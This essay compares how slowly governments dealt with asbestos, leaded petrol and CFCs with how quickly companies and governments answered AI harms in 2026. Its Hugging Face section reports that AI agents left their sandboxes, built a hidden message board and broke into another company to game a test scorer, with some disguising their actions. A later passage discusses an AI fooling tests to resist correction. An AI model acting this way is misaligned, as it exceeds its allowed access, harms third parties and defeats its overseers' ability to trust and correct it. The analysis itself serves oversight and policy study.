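Five conditions plausibly explain why governments dealt with CFCs much faster than with lead or asbestos: a clear cause, few producers, an available substitute, losses that fall on people who can act, and damage that heals. Each condition is more complicated than it sounds.

**A clear cause** helps people agree about a harm, but they can still be slow to act. Smoking made it hard to prove that asbestos caused lung cancer. The link between asbestos and mesothelioma was much clearer, because the disease is very rare in people who haven't been near asbestos. Doctors in South Africa traced exposure in 45 of 47 cases. Britain still took 35 years to go from expert agreement to a full ban.

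With **few producers**, a government has fewer companies to persuade or police. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits, which made a treaty much easier to reach. But leaded petrol had even fewer important producers. General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont jointly created the company that made the additive, and their small number helped them control the research and take the same public position.

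**A substitute** existed in all three cases. Alcohol could stop engines from knocking as well as lead did, and some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s. The speed of correction seems to depend on whether the companies that control the old product can make money from the new one. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, but companies expected much lower profits from alcohol than from lead, and asbestos cartels worked to keep substitutes off the market. Substitutes can also cause new problems. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

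Who was harmed probably explains a lot of the difference in how quickly these harms were corrected. The British asbestos company Turner Brothers made almost £9 million in its best year, 1965, while paying £1 a week to the widows of workers who had died of asbestosis. American carmakers gave up leaded petrol once the lead threatened their own equipment. Damage to the ozone layer threatened everybody with skin cancer, including ministers and company directors.

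**When damage can heal**, people don't respond sooner, but a late response helps much more. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly, but the harm lead had already done to their brains was mostly permanent. A ban on asbestos doesn't help people who have already breathed in enough to cause cancer.

Luck may have mattered too. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman, who led the team that discovered the ozone hole, credits "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of an end to the problem. Three cases are far too few to show how much each condition contributed.

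### Does AI meet these conditions?

AI partly meets the condition about producers, since only a handful of companies can build the most capable models. But others catch up within months, and anyone with a copy of a model can run it privately. Illegal AI training also leaves no trace like the one illegal CFCs eventually leave in the air.

The other conditions look worse. The cause will be clear if an AI system shuts down a power grid and keeps records of doing so, but probably not if people gradually lose influence over institutions that were already changing for other reasons. A narrow or less capable AI might be a good substitute for a dangerous one in some jobs, but the main alternative to general-purpose AI is people, who are slower and cost more. A company that goes back to them may lose business to one that keeps using AI.

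A slow decline would first harm displaced workers and people with little political power, while AI companies and their customers would profit. A sudden catastrophe, by contrast, could kill executives and politicians too. Some of the damage from a slow decline might be reversible, unlike a permanent loss of control over AI. A country could retrain engineers or rebuild trust in its news, though either might take a generation.

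Overall, AI resembles leaded petrol more than CFCs. A few powerful companies make a very useful product, hold much of the evidence about its dangers, and don't pay for most of the harm. But leaders of AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe. The head of General Motors' research on leaded petrol assured the government that streets would be almost free of lead, while admitting that he had no experimental data. Many more people also study AI independently than studied leaded petrol in the 1930s.

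If responses to AI took as long as these did, they would come in time only for very slow harms. If a harm becomes irreversible at 10 times its initial size, a response that takes 13 years, as with CFCs, succeeds only if the harm takes at least 3.9 years to double. A 50-year response requires a doubling time of at least 15 years, and a 101-year response requires about 30. The required doubling times would be even longer if they included the time between a law and its effects. In Davidson's forecast, AI goes from doing a fifth of human work to all of it in about three years, far less time than even the fastest of these responses took.

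However, these lags need not always be so long. Governments may have taken decades to act on asbestos partly because delay had few consequences for them, and they might act much faster if the harm came faster.

### Covid as a test of slow takeoff

Covid suggests that governments can respond quickly. Many that took decades to act on asbestos closed schools and borders within about two months of learning of the virus. But that speed didn't make up for years of poor preparation. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (May 2020), by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, examines three advantages that people hope to gain from a slow takeoff. It argues that all three were available with Covid and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

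The first hoped-for advantage of gradual change is that people can learn from experience. Health authorities had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but didn't adapt those lessons well to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Advanced AI may likewise differ from earlier AI in ways that make the old precautions fail.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that people do not always act on warning signs. Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China. Most still failed to stock up on masks and gowns or build enough testing capacity. These were cheap precautions against a familiar danger, so Krakovna doubts that governments will do better with a danger that is harder to picture.

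Finally, even in a slow takeoff, people may not agree that there is a problem in time to act on it. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed Covid as no worse than flu, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI, and concludes that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

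Her readers disagreed about how much the pandemic proves. One thought that it was a poor guide to AI, for three reasons:

- The pandemic brought many new problems, such as worldwide shortages of masks, whereas the basic reasons why an AI might pursue the wrong goals probably won't change much as AI gets stronger.
- Two months was too slow for Covid but would be plenty in a takeoff that lasted years.
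- AI developers can try to prevent dangerous systems from ever existing, by learning from the failures of weaker ones. Nobody can do that for every new disease.

Another reader replied that the worst failures had nothing to do with the problem being new. American regulators obstructed testing, hospitals were slow to reuse protective equipment they were obviously about to run out of, and officials waited weeks to impose lockdowns after simple arithmetic showed they were needed. The first reader accepted that these failures undermined his point about new problems, but stood by his other two points. He also noted that the world had cut deaths to a fraction of what they could have been.

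A third reader thought that Covid was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, while everyone would see AI spreading through the economy. Krakovna replied by comparing the response during 2020 to a takeoff that lasts months, and the world's readiness before 2020 to a slow takeoff. Readiness was much worse than the response. Scientists developed vaccines within a year of identifying the virus, but governments had spent the previous two decades watching bird flu, swine flu and Ebola without preparing properly for the next disease. Covid is therefore fairly good evidence that governments can move fast in an emergency, though this helps only if the harm is still reversible by then. It also suggests that they are bad at using the years before an emergency to prepare.

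One commenter pointed out that the typical European country had more than ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per million as the best-performing places, such as Taiwan. So competent responses were possible, but that may be less comforting for AI. Taiwan could protect its own people while other governments failed, whereas a dangerous AI built in the most careless country could harm everyone.

Practice seems to help governments respond. In a later comment, Krakovna noted that they generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. But Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there.

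Preparations for the next pandemic have been slow and patchy. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid began, but they left to a later annex one of the hardest questions, which is how to share dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the organisation. Krakovna had also complained that nobody was acting on the possibility that Covid escaped from a laboratory. In May 2025 the US government ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous research that makes germs more harmful or infectious.

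### How far can these cases guide us?

The European Environment Agency's editors chose the cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* knowing how they ended. The book therefore contains many late responses and includes little about hazards that people fixed quickly or warnings that turned out to be wrong. An average taken from its cases would make societies look slower than they are. Most of the contributors knew their subjects extremely well but weren't neutral, because they had taken part in the histories they describe, as the Agency acknowledges. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, and Greenberg had helped to set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases.

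In another respect, the cases may make AI risks look too easy to correct. Asbestos companies hid evidence and lobbied ministers, but a sufficiently capable AI with bad aims could itself resist correction by behaving well during tests, arguing against its own regulation and changing tactics when a rule got in its way. One of Krakovna's readers expects AI risk to become a partisan issue, so that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help block a response. Even an AI without aims of its own could weaken the institutions that are supposed to control it, if regulators come to rely on it for advice or if it fills public debate with propaganda.

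## How quickly have AI harms been answered so far?

Governments took decades to deal with asbestos and leaded petrol, but AI has now caused enough harm that we can examine the responses to it directly. In five recent cases, companies and governments took between a few days and several years to respond. Different steps of the response chain took up the time in different cases. None of the cases came close to a catastrophe, so they can't show how a government would behave during one.

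### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skill with ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a sealed-off virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They turned a shared store of software into a message board, found a way onto the internet, and searched other companies' computers for help.

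Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

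Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, but once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined it. A few refused and called it unethical. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully disguised some of their actions. These were small tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but they could also have fooled a human investigator who trusted the transcripts. Investigators will need such records to find the cause of the next incident.

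OpenAI could have stopped this much earlier. On May 12, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the managers who later handled the security response didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. By July 4, the agents were using the software store so heavily that it crashed. The security team closed some holes and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, but by July 8 the agents had built another.

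The July response was quick but addressed only a symptom, and OpenAI had to resume looking for the cause. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19, and the company linked the attack to its agents the next day. This was ten weeks after the first note and about eight weeks after a team had seen the problem.

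OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The failure therefore looks more like carelessness than a limit of the technology. That suggests a repeat may be preventable, but also that AI companies may be careless when nobody requires them to be careful.

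In response, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August it was still delaying its largest planned training run of that kind. It now requires that agents' reasoning be monitored in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models involved, can use tools. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

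Thirty minutes is about the right timescale for responding to this kind of harm. One agent started the new message board on the evening of July 8, and roughly 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of July 11, which means the number doubled about every seven hours. No parliament or regulator could complete a response chain in that time, so only the company can contain such an incident. Governments can only decide, months before or after, what the company must have in place.

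Outsiders can't easily tell how well the repairs work. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted. METR had urged companies to log incidents like this and let outsiders investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would clearly be better than an arrangement a company negotiates after its own accident.

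People inside OpenAI may also have failed to agree. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If so, better alarms would have solved only part of the problem.

### What did the White House Accord change?

The US government's main public answer came on September 29, exactly ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases the text, in which the companies commit themselves to four layers of control:

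1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they do what people intend, during both training and deployment. It looks for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure that its models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
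4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

These are sensible commitments, and some closely match the problems in the Hugging Face incident. An internal team doing the second layer's job might well have noticed that nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym agents. The third layer would go further than the METR and Redwood investigation, which didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards.

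But Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. All the reporting in the four layers ends at the company's own board, so a company could follow all four without telling a government, or even the victim, that its AI had broken into something.

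People involved disagreed about whether the accord was the end of the response or the beginning. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for slower development, described it as "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The companies and the government agreed on this remedy in ten weeks, which is very fast, partly because it required little of them.

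### The breach Australia didn't know about

How quickly a victim can respond to an AI harm depends partly on when it is told. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI said the breach was unintentional, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor.

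Once the government knew, it ordered a review within the month. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include options for a new criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The recommendation on reporting is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents a duty to report breaches as settled. Any new laws would start in 2027 at the earliest.

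The government learned of the breach three months after it happened, and the recommendations came two months later. How much a duty to report would have shortened the first three months depends on why OpenAI took so long. A deadline of a few days would have saved most of that time if the company knew in June or July and kept quiet, but almost none if it discovered the breach only in September, while going back over old records. A reporting duty therefore works much better when companies also have a duty to monitor.

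Some of the delay may have come from the government itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. The government published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings, so Australians don't have the official account of what went wrong.

### The government that acted in days

The US government showed that a state can act quickly in June, the same month as the Medicare breach. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially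 limited its release of GPT-5.6.

This was by far the fastest response of the cases here. The government acted before it had worked out its voluntary framework, and it did not need a new law or anyone else's agreement. The case is evidence that governments are not always too slow for AI.

The fast response also had drawbacks. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an analysis calling the result a de facto licensing system with many open questions. A normal licensing law would set out what a company has to show, how long the government may take to decide, and how to appeal. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and defend the rule in court if sued. The main export-control statute, from 2018, exempts decisions under it from most of these requirements, which is largely why officials can use it so quickly. In early November,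 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Because so little has been published, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models became safer between June 12 and July 1, or whether the danger justified withdrawing them at all. They also can't rule out a political motive, since many of Trump's supporters hate Amodei, although the request to OpenAI suggests that the government wasn't only interested in Anthropic. A government that acts without debate also loses the chance for someone to point out that it has chosen the wrong remedy. That may be worth accepting for 19 days in an emergency, but it would be a poor way to regulate an industry for years.

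### Chatbots and teenagers

Harm to young people from chatbots has built up more slowly and in private. In November 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to one of the app's characters. The public heard little about the danger until October 2024, when the boy's mother sued the company. The girl's family sued in September 2025, nearly two years after her death.

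From the first lawsuit on, things moved at a moderate pace:

- In October 2024, when the boy's mother sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that points users to a suicide prevention line, along with changes to its models for minors. In December it introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.
- In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month.
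- In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.
- In November 2025, a New York law took effect that requires companion chatbots to respond properly to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. Later that month, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.
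- In January 2026, a similar California law took effect, with extra protections for users whom the company knows to be minors.

The first binding rules came two years after the first known death. People took about half of that time to notice the harm and most of the rest to agree on what to do, while companies tried milder measures.

Nobody has finished the second step, finding the cause. Teenagers killed themselves long before chatbots existed, usually for several reasons at once, and a lonely teenager may turn to a chatbot because of problems that began elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT makes them better or worse off. Several families settled with Character.AI and Google in early 2026,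 so those cases won't produce a court ruling on whether chatbots contributed to the harm.

Lawmakers acted anyway, I think because each family had a written record. A judge or senator could read what the chatbot had told a particular child on a particular night. Asbestos victims had no such record of the moment that harmed them. But the record helps only with the worst cases. If millions of teenagers become slightly lonelier or more dependent over several years, no single conversation will show it, and a rule about suicidal messages won't address it.

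### The law that began before the harm

The European Union tried to act in advance. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others based on how risky they are.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and member states agree on its main terms |
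| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The bans start to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties; most high-risk rules were also due |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk rules |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts |

The high-risk rules cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The Parliament and member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026, three months before the old deadline. Most of these rules will now take effect six years and eight months after the Commission first proposed them. Davidson expects AI to take over most human work in less than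 half that time.

Starting early did help lawmakers regulate general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal had no special rules for these models, but lawmakers could add such rules to the bill they were already considering, and the duties applied less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Starting from nothing would surely have taken longer. The companies behind the most powerful models must now assess the largest risks and report serious incidents.

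However, the postponement shows that a legislature can pass a law and then delay the last step of the chain, putting the law into effect. By then, people tend to count the problem as dealt with, while companies that have had years to see what the law will cost them are pressing for delay.

### Did sudden harms get faster answers?

| Case | First harm or sign | People able to respond learned of it | First action | Binding rules | Slowest step |
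|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026, by OpenAI | None from the accord | Finding the cause |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026, a review | 2027 at the earliest | Noticing |
| Anthropic's models | By June 12, 2026 | By June 12, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | Export controls, at once | None obvious |
| Chatbots and teenagers | November 2023 | October 2024 | October 2024, by Character.AI | November 2025 | Noticing, then agreeing |
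| EU AI Act | Acted in advance | April 2021 | February 2025, first bans | 2025 to 2028 | Taking effect |

Sudden events with a clear culprit got a faster first response. Australia had completed a review and accepted its recommendations within five months of the Medicare breach, whereas nobody had even sued five months after the boy in Florida died.

It is less clear that sudden events lead to stronger responses. The chatbot deaths have led to binding laws, while the Hugging Face attack has led to a voluntary accord and the Medicare breach to a set of plans. Legislatures have had longer to respond to the chatbot deaths, so this may change. But children's deaths also move voters more than stolen passwords do. The Hugging Face attack met several of the conditions for a successful warning shot, but it disrupted almost nobody's daily life.

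The number of people who have to agree explains the differences in speed at least as well as suddenness does. One government department could withdraw Anthropic's models, and OpenAI could stop its own tests on the day of the alarm. A New York law needs a legislature and a governor, and an EU law needs the Parliament and a large majority of 27 governments. Five hand-picked cases can't show which explanation is better, especially since three of them happened within a few months of each other and involved the same government or the same company.

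It is unclear whether any of the responses made AI much safer. The best evidence that one did comes from OpenAI, which found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls it uses for the public version of ChatGPT. But OpenAI tested only its own models, using a test it designed after the incident. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and Meta has disclosed an incident too. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

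The new chatbot rules probably prevent some of the worst conversations. Their effect depends on companies knowing which users are children, and teenagers can try another app if one turns them away. I doubt the number of lonely teenagers talking to chatbots has fallen much.

The rules are also poorly suited to the incident that alarmed people most, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack, and the damage happened during an internal test, so a check before release would not have caught it. The American framework gives officials access to a model shortly before its release, and the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The White House Accord covers training, but no law enforces it. A reporting duty in Australia might cover such incidents if parliament passes one.

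## When can a gradual change no longer be reversed?

The AI harms of 2026 mostly left people free to change course. OpenAI could lock away the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's two withdrawn models were available again within three weeks. Responding slowly to harms like these does damage, but a late correction still works. Extra time helps much less if people are losing the ability to correct a harm while they learn about it. In practice, the point of no return depends on what people have given up by then, though the earlier calculations treated it as a fixed size of harm, such as ten times the initial size.

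### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The social control of technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it, but they can't tell what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

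Slowing a technology's spread helps only if learning about its harms doesn't slow equally. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance that people understand a harm starts at zero and rises 10 percentage points a year, while the chance that they can still undo it starts at 100% and falls 10 points a year. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 16% after two years, peaks at 25% after five and is zero after ten. Now suppose the technology spreads at half the speed. If people learn only by seeing it in use, they also learn half as fast, and the chance of both still peaks at 25%, but after ten years instead of five. If they learn as fast as before, they are certain to understand the harm by year ten, when they still have a 50% chance of being able to undo it.

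Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. Chemists understood the danger of CFCs before anyone saw the damage, and governments got rid of leaded petrol decades after it had become the normal fuel. Collingridge didn't expect better prediction to help much. He blamed long lead times, large scale, competition and entrenched positions for making mature technologies inflexible, and he advised people to prefer decisions they can later reverse or adjust. This is good advice, but competition discourages companies from paying for flexibility.

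### Sunk costs and railway gauges

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become entrenched just because other people already use it. Suppose half of all firms prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each firm values its favourite 10 points more than the alternative. Each firm that adopts a technology makes it 1 point more valuable to later firms, because there will be more trained workers and compatible products. The firms choose one at a time, in random order. Once A leads by more than 10 firms, even those that prefer B choose A, and B never gets another customer. One technology always wins eventually, and which one depends on the random order in which the firms choose.

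Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. In the 1840s most British railways used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, while the Great Western Railway used one of just over 7 feet. The wider gauge did better in official speed trials, but it had under 300 miles of track, compared with about 1,900 for the narrower gauge. The Gauge Act of 1846 made the narrower gauge the standard for most new passenger lines. The United States had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped the narrower British gauge prevail there too.

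But people can undo this kind of lock-in. In 1886, after agreeing on a date and preparing for months, railway companies across the American South moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track over two days so that their trains could run on northern lines. The change was expensive and took a lot of coordination, but a working alternative already existed.

If the leading AI design turns out to be harmful, a safer one may be too far behind to replace it. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that commercial pressure and scientists' desire to beat existing benchmarks concentrate research on a few designs. Something similar happened with nuclear power, where military needs influenced the early choice of reactors more than safety did. Gans suggests that governments fund neglected designs. That would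 be fairly cheap, at least at the research stage, but the neglected designs may not be any safer.

Some decisions about AI become irreversible almost at once, however slowly AI improves overall. After a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall all the copies.

### Skills that nobody practises

An organisation can also lose the people who could do its work without AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how managers might overlook this. AI produces work that looks as good as an expert's, so managers conclude that AI has replaced the expertise and hire fewer beginners. The remaining experts keep the quality up by checking the AI's work and fixing its mistakes. But few young people are learning the job, so eventually nobody can do the checking.

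Rohde's paper reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how common this is. Its best evidence comes from software development. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools are far better now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the result still shows that experts can badly misjudge how much of their work AI is doing.

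A skill gets harder to rebuild as fewer people have it. For example, the electricity company where AI maintains the control software might start with 100 engineers, evenly spread in age, who each have a 40-year career. If it stops hiring, it loses 2.5 engineers a year to retirement. If each engineer can train one beginner at a time and training takes five years, the number of engineers can at best double every five years.

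| Years without hiring | Engineers left | Years needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 30 | 25 | 10 |
| 36 | 10 | 17 |
| 40 | 0 | Nobody left to teach |

The company could wait 20 years and still recover quickly, but waiting another 20 would be disastrous. The real figures would be worse because the table leaves out people who retire during the recovery.

A company that has lost a skill might be able to get it from somewhere else. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Merchant officers had kept learning the method, and textbooks explain it. It would be much harder to recover a skill that every company had abandoned and nobody had fully written down. AI could record what experts know and teach it to beginners, but this may not help if people need to do without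 AI.

Most lost skills don't matter. Few people today can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Losing a skill to AI is dangerous only where AI might fail badly or people might need to withdraw it, such as in power grids, hospitals and armies.

### People who depend on the system

Widespread use of a technology gives some people a reason to keep it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the time experts know which controls are desirable, groups with an interest in the technology obstruct them. Jedlička's "AI-loyalists" would be one such group, but many other people would have only a small stake. A teacher whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies has some reason to oppose strict rules, and so does a town that pays for its schools by taxing a data centre.

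Governments can sometimes buy such people off. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million, or about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. This was deeply unjust, but it helped get the law through Parliament. But compensation gets more expensive as an industry grows. If buying out an industry costs 1% of national output today and the industry doubles every year, the same deal five years from now will cost 32% of today's output.

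### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Sunk costs, lost skills and vested interests make it hard to go back, but a determined majority could still insist on it. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, is about what happens when the majority loses that power. The name adapts the "resource curse" of states whose oil income lets them neglect their people, with AI in place of oil. This part of gradual disempowerment is especially hard to reverse because people would lose the leverage they need to do so.

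People could pass laws to protect themselves while they still have influence. The essays support better institutions but argue that these won't be stable by themselves, because people may lose their economic value before reformers finish their work. This problem would probably be worst if a society recognised the danger of full automation and then fully automated within a single election cycle.

The essays therefore recommend keeping people economically useful for as long as possible. Developers could focus on tools that make workers more productive, such as better interfaces and models that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge. This would give people more time to organise and a better chance of acquiring a share of the AI economy. But the essays acknowledge that AI agents working alone may eventually be more competitive, and employers would then have to give up profits to keep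 people involved. The plan seems more likely to delay the problem by some years than to solve it, and ownership would have to spread quickly in those years.

Some safety measures could make this problem worse. Putting all advanced AI under one national project or global authority might prevent a rogue AI or an engineered pandemic, but it would also give a few people control over the main source of wealth. According to the essays, a warning shot could make such measures politically possible. The essays cite the Soviet Union, where supposedly temporary powers ended up in Stalin's hands. This example is a good reason to worry about permanent emergency powers, but a weaker reason to oppose restrictions in general. A rule that expires after two years unless parliament renews it is much easier to undo than a monopoly on AI.

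### AI that enforces fixed goals

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, partly because dictators die and soldiers change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove both weaknesses. They mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A sufficiently dominant group with AGI, they argue, could:

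1. **Preserve its goals exactly.** It could store an AI that understands them in detail and keep copies in many places. Standard methods for correcting digital errors would stop the copies from degrading.
2. **Keep pursuing them.** Loyal AIs could replace officials, police and soldiers. If one of them seemed to be drifting from the original goals, the group could restart an early copy and ask for its judgement.
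3. **Defend itself.** It could watch for anyone building dangerous weapons or a rival power, and could prepare for natural disasters.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are describing what would be technically possible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to build one. They also assume that people can learn to make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. If people can't, they think AI with the wrong goals would likely end up in charge, which would be no easier to reverse.

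In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. A world government wouldn't need the technology for permanent rule at the start. If it is secure for 10 years, it can use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

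Whether a government can stay in power indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If it has a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The last good opportunity to remove it may then come in the first decade, long before anyone has the means to rule forever.

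People may also have to make several irreversible decisions in quick succession. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People usually improve their institutions by trial and error, which takes time even when the errors are reversible.

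Some lock-in would be good. For example, countries could use AI to enforce a treaty banning a terrible weapon. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values. Lock-in is most dangerous when a society fixes its goals before thinking them through and leaves no way to change them.

### Could it really last for millions of years?

No government has lasted close to a million years, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. This analogy shows that a stable future can follow an eventful past, but it gives no reason to expect stability soon. To support that claim, he relies on his claims about what AI will make possible.

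Even tiny risks add up over such long periods. A regime with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year has about an even chance of lasting 700 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to stay below one in a million.

AI may not reduce the risk that far. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They also accept that AIs might change their values as they learn, as people do. A cautious regime could forbid any reasoning that might have this effect, but it might then have to stop philosophy and perhaps technological progress too. It could safely do that only if no rivals kept advancing.

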